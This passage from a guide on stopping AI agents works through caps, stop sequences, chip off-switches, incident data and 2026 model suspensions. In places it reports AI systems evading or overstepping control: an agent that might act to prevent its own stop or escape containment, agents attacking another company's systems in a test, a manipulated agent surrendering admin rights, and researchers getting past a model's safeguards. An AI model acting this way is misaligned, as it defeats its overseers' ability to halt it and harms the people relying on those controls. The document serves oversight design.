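| $50,000 | 20 | $4,000 | $25,000 | $29,000 |
| $75,000 | 4 | $800 | $37,500 | $38,300 |
| $100,000 | 1 | $200 | $50,000 | $50,200 |

The $50,000 cap is the cheapest. The frequency of runaways is a guess, but the result does not depend on it much. If the agent ran away only once in 20 years, a $75,000 cap would be slightly better than the $50,000 cap, costing $4,550 a year instead of $6,500. The $30,000 cap would still be the worst by far, because it is so close to normal traffic that it trips almost every day. Staff who face that many false alarms may also stop investigating them.

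The calculation leaves out slow faults. An agent that wrongly pays out an extra $20,000 an hour stays under the $50,000 cap in an ordinary hour and loses $160,000 in a day. A second cap of $250,000 on the day's total would stop it after about five and a half hours, by which time it would have lost $108,000. Lowering the daily cap would catch the fault sooner but stop the agent on more busy days. Comparing payments with invoices would work better if the extra payments had no matching invoices.

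Even in trading, SEC staff leave the threshold to the broker's reasonable judgement. The broker should be able to show why it chose that threshold, how it meaningfully limits the broker's exposure and how the broker checks that it remains appropriate.

Brokers still get this wrong. The *Market Access Rule* page from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists unreasonable thresholds, controls that exclude certain types of order, and vendors' tools that firms do not understand. Knight's cap on how far an order's price could differ from the market price excluded orders that arrived before the market opened, which included all 212 of the orders.

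Exceptions need limits too. The company might raise its cap to $100,000 for a busy day at the end of the month and forget to lower it. FINRA mentions documenting the reason for any change and making sure temporary changes revert. The EU's rules let a firm send an order its controls have blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. Risk management staff must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it.

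### Where the comparison with trading breaks down

Knight's failure suggests that limits on an AI agent belong after the agent's last decision. Knight had several controls on orders before they reached the router, but the router itself malfunctioned. The invoice company should put its cap in the gateway, which payments reach after the agent has made its last decision, because checks on incoming invoices cannot stop the agent from paying them twice.

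The comparison is weaker for measuring harm. A broker can express its losses in dollars and add them up almost immediately. If the invoice agent emails the bank details of 1,000 suppliers to the wrong person, the harm doesn't count toward a spending cap. The company can cap the number of emails, deletions or records instead, but these counts measure severity poorly. One email disclosing a confidential bid to a supplier's competitor may do more harm than 500 mistaken payment reminders.

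Knight lost $460 million, and its trades also moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so other investors received better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

A trader can also usually reverse a position at some price. Knight lost about 7% of the value of the positions it had built up by mistake. But a company that pays a stranger may lose the whole amount, and it cannot make a disclosed secret private again.

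Harm can also continue after the agent stops. Chen and colleagues list lasting wrong settings as a possible result of an agent's mistake. If the agent has saved a wrong account number, clerks who take over the payments by hand will keep sending money to that account. The exposure formula covers only the time until the agent halts, so it underestimates such losses.

Finally, a trading firm reaches the market through an exchange. The EU's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have arrangements for suspending a firm's access and cancelling transactions. An AI agent may instead act through a bank, an email provider and dozens of websites, none of which handles everything it does. For payments, the invoice company's bank is the closest equivalent to an exchange. The bank can set its own daily limit on the agent's account, which would hold even if the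 company's gateway failed, but it cannot limit what the agent sends by email.

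## Build a stop that leaves things safe

A cap can hold back the invoice agent's payments, but the agent keeps reading invoices, looking up suppliers and retrying whatever the gateway refused. Someone still has to stop the agent itself. If they stop it between sending a payment and recording it, the agent will pay the same invoice again when it restarts. Similarly, a factory machine that stops badly can injure someone, so factory safety standards cover how a machine comes to rest as well as how a person triggers the stop.

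### Three ways to stop a machine

ISO 13850 is the international standard for emergency stops on machinery. As Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a single human action must trigger the stop, and the stop must override all other functions.

A second standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop. In category 0, as the equipment maker Schneider Electric explains, the machine's moving parts lose power at once and come to rest without control. In category 1, the power stays on until the machine has stopped under control, then goes off. In category 2, the machine stops under control and the power stays on afterward. The standard covers only machinery, but each category has a rough equivalent for the invoice agent.

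| Category | The machine | The invoice agent | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once | The company shuts down its server | A payment has left but is missing from the records |
| 1 | Stops under control, then loses power | It records its current payment, then loses its access | It runs for a few more seconds |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps power | It pauses but stays logged in | A fault or an intruder can start payments again |

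The safest category depends on the machine. Cutting the power works for a saw that stops quickly, but it might make a robot arm drop a heavy part it is holding overhead. *Stop Categories*, an article on machine safety, recommends a mechanical brake or something similar for such loads. It suggests category 2 for devices that need power to stay safe, such as a magnet holding up scrap metal. But the standards don't allow category 2 for emergency stops, because a machine that still has power can hurt someone. By the same reasoning, the company can pause the invoice agent for maintenance, but an emergency stop should end by revoking the agent's access.

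An emergency stop is also only a backup. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* calls it a "complementary protective measure", meaning it supplements the main ways of reducing risk. For the invoice agent, the main ways are narrow permissions, caps and approvals.

### From the escalator to the AI agent

Perez, a law professor, describes four paradigms of stopping: the escalator, the process plant, the railway and the AI agent.

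An escalator is the simplest case because anyone can see the danger, anyone may press the button, and stopping usually makes riders safer. But a sudden stop can throw people forward, so Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop" for ordinary halts that brought the steps to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). People may also fail to use the button. In February 2026, a man was trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than twenty minutes while riders walked past without pressing the button, and he died ten days later.

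Abruptly stopping a process plant, such as a refinery, may cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, because the running process controls heat, pressure and reactive material. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. An automatic system of sensors and valves can also bring it to a defined safe state, and in a common design a loss of power also brings the plant to that state.

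On a railway, stopping one train changes what the trains behind it can safely do. In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a train stopped on the line to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay detonators, small charges that went off under the wheels of the next train to warn its driver. If no further signal followed the explosion, the driver had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

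When a passenger pulls the alarm on a modern train between stations, it alerts the driver, who may continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. People who use a stop also need to know that it has worked. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London, and passengers who had pulled the alarm saw little or no response. About thirteen of them climbed down onto the track.

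A vehicle can also be dangerous after it has stopped if switching off its engine weakens its brakes. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on its air brakes. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, which left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and 47 people died.

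AI agents combine these difficulties. An agent runs on a model, tools and cloud services that different companies control, so stopping one part may leave the others running. The order in which the parts are stopped can matter, as in a plant, and other people's systems may depend on the agent, as on a railway. A capable agent might also act to prevent the stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

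### What has to halt

A language model can't pay an invoice by itself. It produces a request, which an ordinary program with access to the bank carries out. Perez sees this as an opportunity, because conventional measures such as revoking a password or closing an account will stop the program whatever the model produces.

The company still has six things to deal with.

| Part of the agent's work | What halting it prevents | What may continue |
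|---|---|---|
| Model inference (the model producing output) | New decisions | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Running processes | New requests from those programs | Copies that another server starts automatically |
| Credentials | New logins to the bank, email or company records | Sessions already open, if the service doesn't check again |
| Scheduled jobs | Automatic restarts and retries | Jobs set up in someone else's system, such as a standing order |
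| Sub-agents | Work the agent has passed to other agents | Work they have passed on in turn |
| Actions already sent | Nothing, since the company can only try to recall them | Payments, emails and changes to records |

Switching off an agent's model deals with only the top row. Payments already in the program's queue could still go out.

Setting up agents' access in advance makes the other rows easier. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* quotes security specialists who recommend giving each agent a separate identity from the person who launched it, so the company can revoke the agent's access without locking out that person. They also recommend credentials that expire, so that a forgotten sub-agent eventually loses access.

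### Halting the invoice agent halfway through a batch

Suppose the agent starts work at 9 a.m. and someone corrupts the list of supplier bank accounts at noon. A clerk notices at 1 p.m., when the agent has sent 500 of the day's 1,000 payments. The 125 payments sent since noon, worth $250,000, have wrong account numbers. The bank has completed 95 of them and is still holding the other 30. The agent has sent its latest payment but not yet recorded it. Two sub-agents are checking supplier details, and a scheduled job resubmits failed payments every half hour.

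The company could halt the agent in this order:

1. **Block payments at the gateway.** This takes a second and doesn't depend on the agent. Until then, the fault misdirects about $4,200 a minute.
2. **Ask the bank to cancel the 30 orders it is holding.** If the bank agrees in time, this saves about $60,000. The gateway's own bank login should stay active for this step, just as a category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine is still.
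3. **Switch off the retry job and any program that restarts the agent after a crash.** Either could bring back what the later steps shut down.
4. **Give the agent ten seconds to record its latest payment.** The company should skip this step if it suspects the agent itself, and rely on the bank's records instead.
5. **Revoke the credentials of the agent and both sub-agents.** Any process that the company has overlooked can then do little harm.
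6. **Copy the logs, the corrupted list and the state of the task** to storage that the agent cannot change.
7. **End the processes.** The agent's model inference ends too, because nothing is calling the model any more.
8. **Compare the bank's records with the invoices.** This will reveal the latest payment if the agent never recorded it.

Unplugging the server would also have stopped new payments from the agent. But the 30 orders would have gone through unless someone called the bank, and the company might have lost the logs it needed to work out what happened. If another server had then restarted the agent, it would have resumed making payments from the same corrupted list.

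The right order of steps depends on the fault. If the agent were emailing bank details to strangers, the company should revoke its email access first. If the gateway had failed, the company should start by asking the bank to freeze the account.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez points out that it doesn't define one. The invoice company can write its own definition. The halted agent is in a safe state when:

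- no payment can leave unless a person makes it;
- every invoice has a known status;
- nothing will restart by itself;
- clerks have a list of bank accounts that they have checked against a separate record;
- someone is paying the invoices that cannot wait.

If the bank cancels the 30 orders, the company has 375 invoices paid before the fault, 95 paid to the wrong accounts, 30 with cancelled payments and 500 not yet started. It still owes money on the last three groups, 625 invoices in all. Recovering the $190,000 sent to strangers may take weeks, but the state can be safe before then because the loss is no longer growing.

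Most of this loss comes from payments that the bank completed before anyone noticed the fault. If the gateway had held each payment for an hour, the company could have cancelled all 125 and lost nothing. Perez proposes that the law require such delays for actions harmful enough to justify them, except where waiting is itself dangerous. Examples include holding transfers before they become final and keeping deleted data recoverable.

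### Narrow and broad stops

The invoice company stopped its agent with controls it owned or could reach by telephone. Other incidents may call for action by a cloud company, a model provider or a data centre. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes possible interventions at levels ranging from software and communications to chips and electricity. Each level has an owner who is technically able to carry out the stop and who may not be the system's developer. Stops at each level can be narrow or broad.

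The table applies this distinction to the parts of an agent, drawing largely on Perez's account of who typically controls them.

| Level | Narrow stop | Broad stop | Who usually controls it | What else the broad stop disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and services | Block the agent's payments | Cut off all its tools | The company using the agent | Harmless work, such as flagging duplicates |
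| The agent's program | End one process | Shut down its server | The company or its cloud operator | Other programs on the server |
| The model | Close one customer's access | Stop the model for everyone | The model provider | Every customer of the model |
| Network | Block one address | Disconnect many addresses | The company on its own network, internet providers beyond it | Everyone who shares those connections |
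| Chips | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a data centre | The data centre, or a chip maker or regulator that controls access | All computing in the data centre |
| Electricity | Cut power to one chip | Cut power to a data centre | The data centre or its electricity supplier | The same, and possibly the logs |

Ji and colleagues advise using the least disruptive intervention that will halt the incident. To do this, whoever orders the stop needs to know where the incident originates, who owns the right control, how to contact them and how to check that the stop has worked. For the corrupted list, the control is the gateway, and the check is whether the bank has received any orders since the block.

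The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can close the account or block the address. If an agent has escaped from a contained environment without its operator's knowledge, halting it may require several broader stops by different owners. The harm to bystanders from these stops may be easier to justify in that case, but the stops also require more coordination.

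Sometimes a narrow stop isn't available. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access did not return until 1 July. A company whose invoice agent ran on one of those models would have lost the agent for over two weeks, even if it was working perfectly.

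### Off-switches in AI chips

Some researchers want to build the stop into the chips that run AI models, mainly because chips can be stolen or smuggled. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline and in an unknown location, so these designs make the chip stop unless it keeps receiving permission to run.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes placing thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout each chip. Each block controls some simple operation that the chip needs, such as part of its addition logic, and works as follows:

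1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and its part of the chip does not work.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a secret key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit. If they match, it adds to its allowance.
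5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts its part of the chip.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. Because the chip stores only the public key, taking it apart would not reveal the secret key.

Thousands of blocks also make the chip harder to unlock. An attacker usually needs only one weakness, but here he would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

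Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not shut down legitimate users. But the chip may then keep running for days after the authoriser decides to stop it. If the invoice agent ran on such a chip, a three-day licence would let a corrupted account list misdirect $6 million. An expiring licence could eventually disable a stolen chip, but it would be a poor emergency stop, because it would act slowly and halt everything on the chip, including work unrelated to the fault.

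The secret keys would be an obvious target for attackers, who could steal them to issue unlimited licences or destroy every copy to permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, storing the keys in special hardware modules, and requiring several independent parties to act together to use them. However, one expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that security researchers had broken the guarantees of such modules whenever they got hold of them.

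Petrie's security blocks are designed for future chips. An earlier proposal could be deployed sooner because it changes only firmware, the basic software built into a device. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, estimated that existing chips could support licensing within a year if they had certain common security features, which the H100 appeared to have. Without hardware changes, however, this version is open to physical attack.

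Chip makers also have commercial reasons to resist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that tighter security could delay the whole product or change its supply chain, because the chip that enforces the licence is the same one that customers buy for its speed. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, objects that off-switches would make American chips more expensive and leave buyers worried that the US government could shut down their computers. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown might reassure foreign buyers, but Petrie leaves open who would make these decisions.

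*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips as possible controls at data centres. But Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company frameworks on AI and found none in force that covers the chips themselves.

### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on suitable equipment. The developer can stop offering the model but cannot shut down the copies on other people's computers.

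Even when a single company holds a model, it can be hard to be certain that the model has been destroyed. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had developed with data from its users' photographs. Perez explains that outsiders cannot easily confirm deletion, because weights are quick to copy and further training can make a derived model hard to recognise. The FTC therefore relied on the company's sworn statement. Destroying an open-weight model would require everyone who had downloaded it to delete their copies, and nobody has a full list of those people.

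Websites that distribute models could remove a model from their catalogues, which would slow new downloads but not affect earlier ones. Similarly, when a court makes a search engine remove a link, the page becomes harder to find but stays online. Chip licences could make it possible to stop downloaded copies, but only those running on chips with an off-switch.

If the invoice company runs an open-weight model on its own server, it can shut down both the model and the agent's program without asking anyone. It also won't lose its agent if a provider withdraws the model from all customers. But nobody can shut down all the copies that others are running.

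That leaves people to defend their own systems. A security executive quoted by IT Brew compares a universal AI switch to shutting down the internet worldwide, and recommends controlling your own agents and keeping outside ones out. The invoice company's bank, for example, can reject a suspicious payment without knowing which model requested it. Only withholding the weights fully prevents copies from spreading, so developers need to consider before they publish that they can't recall them.

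### What stopping costs

A stop can harm people who depend on the system. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent would not restart the plants. They would take days to return to capacity, and people would need water in the meantime.

He proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities have a duty to maintain a minimum level of service when AI fails. They would need to be able to sort patients by urgency, authorise payments or keep water flowing, but would not have to match their normal performance.

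The invoice company can calculate its own minimum. Suppose 100 of each day's 1,000 invoices are due at once and the other 900 in 30 days. Processing an invoice by hand takes six minutes, so one clerk can handle 80 a day. Matching the agent would take more than 12 clerks, but two would be enough for the urgent invoices. After about a month, the other 900 a day would start to fall due and the two clerks could no longer keep up. The safe state would therefore last only about a month, and the company should know that limit before it needs to stop the agent.

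The fallback should also be independent of whatever has failed. A second agent on the same model would not help if the provider withdrew that model. Clerks are a better fallback if they still know how to do the job, which is another reason to have reviewers process invoices by hand one morning a week. The clerks also need copies of the invoices and account records that the agent cannot alter.

People can also misuse a stop mechanism. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. AI agents may be easier to fool than train crews. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges.

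Attackers may also try to disable the safety system. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later named Triton, built to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. A company that never tests or inspects its stop mechanism might not notice such tampering until it needs the stop.

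Perez recommends checking, independently of the agent, who issued a stop command and whether they had the authority to issue it. But checks take time, so where an agent controls physical equipment, he would also require a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use without a password. His example is an agent-controlled oven that overheats when only a child is at home.

The invoice company can apply stricter checks to requests for shutdown steps that are harder to reverse. If a prankster blocks payments at the gateway for an hour, about 125 suppliers get their money an hour late. If he gets the company to revoke every credential and end every process, the company may need days to restore the agent. It can make the payment block easy to trigger and require proof of identity for the rest of the sequence.

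## Decide who may stop the system, on what evidence, and when it may restart

Even a stop that anyone can trigger depends on someone deciding to trigger it, as a death on an escalator near Boston showed. At 4:58 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, and his clothing caught in the moving steps and tightened around his throat. According to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), more than a dozen people passed him in the next 22 minutes. Two tried briefly to help, but nobody pressed the emergency stop. An employee stopped the escalator at 5:21.

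The riders needed no permission or training to press the red "STOP" button. The inspector on duty had started work at 4:45 but was still going through the checklist for opening the station.

In July the same escalator caught another rider's clothing. This time the person ahead pressed the button, and the rider had only a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). The transit authority had run a campaign about the buttons after McCluskey's death, which may have helped, though two accidents are too few to tell.

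### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that stopping a system requires institutions as well as a device to stop it. He asks what people can interrupt, who has the authority to do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. All four questions had easy answers at Davis station, but the stop still came too late. A company therefore has to decide who is required to stop the system, as well as who is allowed to.

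Stops differ in how quickly people can use them and whom they harm. The invoice agent has a payment block that is easy to undo and a full shutdown that may take days to reverse, so the company needs a separate rule for each.

Authority can be divided in the same way. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge the authority to order one. The division makes sense because a badly executed shutdown can itself cause an accident. Blocking payments is less risky, so any clerk should be able to do it. The full shutdown needs someone who knows the correct order of steps.

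People often carry on even when they have enough evidence to stop. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators attributed a high-pressure alarm to a familiar fault, but the cause was a toxic chemical, which killed four workers. Airlines require pilots to break off a landing when the approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that they do so in only about 3% of such cases. It helps to decide in advance which signs require a stop, so that nobody has to argue about it during an emergency.

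The invoice company can calculate how much evidence it needs before blocking payments. A corrupted list of bank accounts misdirects $250,000 an hour, while blocking payments for an hour on a false alarm costs about $200. Blocking is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above $200 ÷ $250,000, or one in 1,250. If the bank could recover 70% of the money, the threshold would rise to about one in 375. Both thresholds are low, so a clerk with a reasonable suspicion should block payments before investigating. The full shutdown costs more and prevents less loss once payments have stopped, so it calls for stronger evidence.

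A trigger that is too sensitive would still cause needless blocks. Suppose a quarter of the agent's errors are wrong account numbers, so that on average one supplier every two days reports missing money. If two such complaints in a day triggered a block, there would be about 23 blocks a year by chance alone. Requiring three would reduce that to about four. Three is the better choice, because a corrupted list affects so many suppliers that the third complaint should soon follow the second.

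The complaints also raise the question of whose knowledge counts. Anyone can see a person trapped in an escalator, but a refinery relies on trained operators. Perez finds that when an AI agent goes wrong, the developer, the deployer and the user each know part of what happened, and the law provides no way to combine what they know. When a payment is misdirected, the supplier knows that the money hasn't arrived, the bank knows which account received it, and the IT staff can see what the agent did. The supplier can't reach the gateway, so the company has to pass the supplier's complaint quickly to someone who can.

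### When a stopped system may run again

None of the forty AI laws, standards and company frameworks in Perez's survey fully explains when a halted system may resume. Aviation has a more developed practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, days after its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. China had grounded the plane two days earlier and the European regulator one day earlier. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020 but required specified corrections to each aircraft before it could fly.

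In 2013 the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents. Flights could resume once operators had modified the battery system by an approved method. Neither order set a return date or required the accident investigation to finish first.

The FAA thus needed less evidence to ground the aircraft than to let them fly again. That is sensible when stopping by mistake does much less harm than failing to stop when necessary. It also puts the burden of the delay on the people who can fix the fault, although passengers and airlines bear it too.

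Sometimes a regulator can have a system changed without stopping it. In 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars over their Autosteer feature by sending them a software update, and the cars stayed on the road. Similarly, the invoice company can let the agent keep proposing payments while a person approves each one.

### A stop rule for the invoice agent

The company could fit its rule on one page. (The people are invented.)

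1. **Blocking payments.** Anyone in the accounts office may block the agent's payments at the gateway without asking. Joan Peters, the payments manager, must do so when a trigger in rule 2 occurs. Tom Reilly has the same duty when she is away, and one of them is always on call while the agent runs.
2. **Triggers.** Peters must block payments, or keep them blocked, when:
   - the $50,000 hourly cap on unapproved payments trips;
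   - three suppliers in one day report missing money that the bank shows as paid;
   - two completed payments in one day turn out to have gone to account numbers that differ from the separate record;
   - the monitoring screen stops updating while payments continue.
3. **Full shutdown.** Only Anita Shah, the head of IT, or her deputy Paul Brandt may revoke the agent's credentials and end its processes. They first call back whoever asked, on a number the company already holds.
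4. **Objections.** No manager may order a clerk to lift a block. A manager who disagrees can ask Peters to investigate faster.
5. **Mistaken stops.** The company does not discipline anyone who blocks payments in good faith, and it pays any late fees itself. It may discipline someone who does it as a prank.
6. **False alarms.** If Peters finds that nothing was wrong, she records the reason and lifts the block.
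7. **Restart after a real fault.** Peters and Shah must both confirm in writing that:
   - they know what failed;
   - a test that reproduces the fault no longer leads to a wrong payment;
   - every invoice has a known status;
   - the list of bank accounts matches the separate record.
8. **First day back.** The agent sends at most 240 payments, and a reviewer approves each one.
9. **Unknown cause.** If nobody can find the fault, the agent may only propose payments, and a person approves each one until they do.

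The rule names Peters and Reilly because if the duty belonged to the whole office, it might not get done. Others can still act if both are slow.

Protecting honest mistakes means the company will have some unnecessary stops, but discouraging people from stopping the system can be worse. Washington's transit authority once did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because officials feared that pranksters would use them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled him. London instead handles pranks by fining people who use an emergency system "without reasonable cause". A clerk who misreads a bank statement has a reasonable cause, so rule 5 protects her.

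The restart depends on fixing the particular fault because a good first day proves little. An agent that got one payment in 100 wrong, five times its usual rate, would still have about a 9% chance of handling 240 payments without an error. The test in rule 7 is also limited, because it can show only that the known fault is gone.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,400 incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Its May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He used 80 incidents to develop rules for classifying them, then applied the rules to the other 1,400.

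Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every incident without seeing each other's answers. They first judged whether AI was central to the harm, and 1,213 incidents met that test. For those, they recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez set the questions before the coding began. He settled disagreements between the models by a procedure he registered before applying it to the full set, and he decided the hard cases himself.

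In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops came mostly from institutions:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting the system off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

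Microsoft made one of the private decisions in 2016, when it took its chatbot Tay offline within a day because of its racist output.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, a stop was available but no one used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but people lacked either the authority or the technology to stop the system, and Perez recorded which was missing.

| Type of harm | Incidents | Authority missing | Technology missing |
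|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 139 | 92% | 8% |
| Societal | 143 | 90% | 10% |
| Informational | 286 | 83% | 17% |
| Physical | 64 | 20% | 80% |
| All | 632 | 80% | 20% |

The invoice agent's errors cause economic harm, and in incidents with that kind of harm the missing element was nearly always authority. But the agent also acts by itself, and in 30 of 35 incidents involving such systems the missing element was technology. Most of these involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents. The company can't tell from either result whether it lacks authority or technology, so it should check for both.

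The 80% figure isn't the failure rate of stops, because an incident is less likely to reach the press, and then the database, if somebody stops the system before it does any damage. The collection also favours recent and visible harms, such as deepfakes.

The coding involved difficult judgements. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, most of them hard, and changed the coding of five.

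Some of the boundaries are also hard to follow. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its test programme after Elaine Herzberg's death as a stop. He doesn't count a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots days after one had run into a child, because that harm was already complete. But the harm to Herzberg was also complete when Uber suspended its programme.

The split between authority and technology is the least certain result. Perez has no measure of how far the models agreed on it, and it depends heavily on his rule that harm from AI-generated content on platforms counts as a lack of authority. His rules also state that no technology can reliably screen such content in advance, and he acknowledges that another researcher might class many of these cases as technical. Classing them as a lack of authority may account for some of the large contrast with physical harm.

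### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a US government order took two AI models out of service, including one that hundreds of millions of people could use. Anthropic had released both models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They had the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

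At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The US government issued the order under its export controls, the rules on what foreigners may buy or use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

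Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, Americans lost access too. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Such checks would allow a narrower stop next time but would require companies to collect more personal information from all their users.

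The order was based on a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the demonstration.

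Anthropic complied but objected that one narrow way around the safeguards should not be enough to recall a product on that scale. It argued that this standard would stop every leading company from releasing new models, because all safeguards in the industry have similar weaknesses. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but wanted that power to come with a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

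On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable became available worldwide again on 1 July. In the meantime Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless requests from programmers more often.

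Almost all of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in showing that the danger was small. The government has not published its order, and Perez notes that its legal basis is unstated, so an outsider can't tell whether officials had other evidence or overreacted. The order led to a new classifier, but that doesn't establish that the change was worth withdrawing both models for more than two weeks.

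Perez's four questions help explain why the dispute was so hard to settle. Anthropic could easily stop the models, but only for everyone. The two sides disagreed about what evidence was enough and whose assessment should prevail, and they had no agreed procedure for deciding. The order also came without published conditions for restarting, so Anthropic's customers couldn't know whether to wait or switch to another model.

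### Companies that stop themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have also halted some of their own work. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its latest models' reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. The pause followed a test in which its agents attacked another company's systems. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

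In late September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It committed to resuming training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

These pauses show that companies can stop expensive work without waiting for an order. Companies also know their systems best and can act within hours. But "confident" is a much weaker condition than the FAA's, because OpenAI decides for itself whether it is confident. The FAA named the corrections, and a regulator could check whether an aircraft had received them. An AI company could set a condition closer to the FAA's by publishing the test its safeguards must pass and letting an outside evaluator run it.

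In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checkpoints on what models can do. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez objects that such proposals concern the pace of development, not how to stop a system that is already running. Evaluators could still help with stopping a running system if they had the right to see the evidence and publish their disagreement.

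### Should governments have the authority?

The best argument for government authority is that a company earns money from a system whose failures harm other people. Even an honest company may stop too late, because the cost of stopping is visible every day and the harm only occasionally. It also can't stop a competitor's system. Authority was often missing in the incidents Perez studied, which gives some support for government authority, though that result depends partly on how he classified deepfakes. According to Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, some recent US proposals would let officials order the use of an AI kill switch.

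Critics of an AI kill switch worry first that it will be used unnecessarily. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger the switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. They also cite polling in which half of US adults wanted AI development paused. Given that public opinion, an official may be blamed more for stopping a system too late than for stopping it unnecessarily.

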